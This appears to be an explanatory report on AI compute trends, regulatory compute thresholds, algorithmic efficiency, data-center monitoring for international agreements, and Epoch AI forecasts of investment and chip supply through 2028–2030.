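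Better algorithms weaken the second assumption, as Kaplan's disclosure shows. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can exclude capable models. He said that relying on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

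Lowering the threshold helps only for a limited time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, the requirement for a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fall below 10^25 in about 15 months.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large data centers have the same problem. backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for them, since an 18-megawatt site is much easier to hide than a one-gigawatt site. After two more years of sixfold gains, three racks could do the work of a hundred. Nesov replies that how bad this is depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guesses that a model as capable as Fable 5.0 would take about 10^26 operations even with Anthropic's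 newest methods, which a secret project would also have to discover or steal.

Other proposals cover more than a single training run. For voluntary limits on development, Anthropic wants to combine tests of finished models with measures of how well they can evade monitoring and how much they help build their successors. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would cap the share of computing power each company uses for research that makes models more capable, and have auditors verify how the company divides all its computing power. In their hypothetical example, a developer uses 64% for that research and 19% for customers. This approach fits how developers use their hardware better than a per-model threshold does, but it requires far more access to a company's records.

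### Forecasts for 2028–2030

One argument for continued fast growth is that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the price of renting a GPU rose about 30% over the first months of the year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The two companies can also grow faster than the industry for a while by taking over capacity that others use now.

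That room runs out, however. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. With the slower growth estimated above, they would need nearly all the world's AI chips by the end of 2028. By then, either their growth has to slow or chip production has to speed up.

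Expanding computing capacity faster would take a huge amount of money. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* adds that this spending was on track to exceed the companies' operating cash flow by the end of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. Once the leading developers have used up the spare capacity, quadrupling their own every year would require investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy. The time needed to build chip factories and sites with power would also limit growth.

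A commenter on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reaches a similar date from the size of training systems, which has grown about 12-fold every two years since 2022. The commenter counts the gigawatt systems of 2026 as the second of three such steps. The third would come in 2028, around when Feynman is due.

Computing capacity would still grow during a slowdown. Even if investment stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips to the ones they have, and each generation would do more per dollar. Developers would probably first notice higher prices and longer waits for computing power.

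Others think chips matter less than this debate assumes. Kaplan's figures support this view, and *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow.

The main question is whether algorithms can keep improving without more hardware. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements also yield large gains only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, a method saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer limited to small experiments might never notice the larger gain. Anthropic makes the strongest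 case for efficiency, yet it is also quadrupling its spending on computing every year, which would make little sense if efficiency could replace hardware.

If a hardware slowdown cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to twofold a year, AI progress might be about a quarter slower, by a rough calculation. This assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year, so the combined annual gain would fall from the equivalent of 30 times as much compute to 12 times, and that capabilities rise with the logarithm of compute, as they tend to do. Progress would slow further if a shortage of chips for experiments also held back the algorithms.
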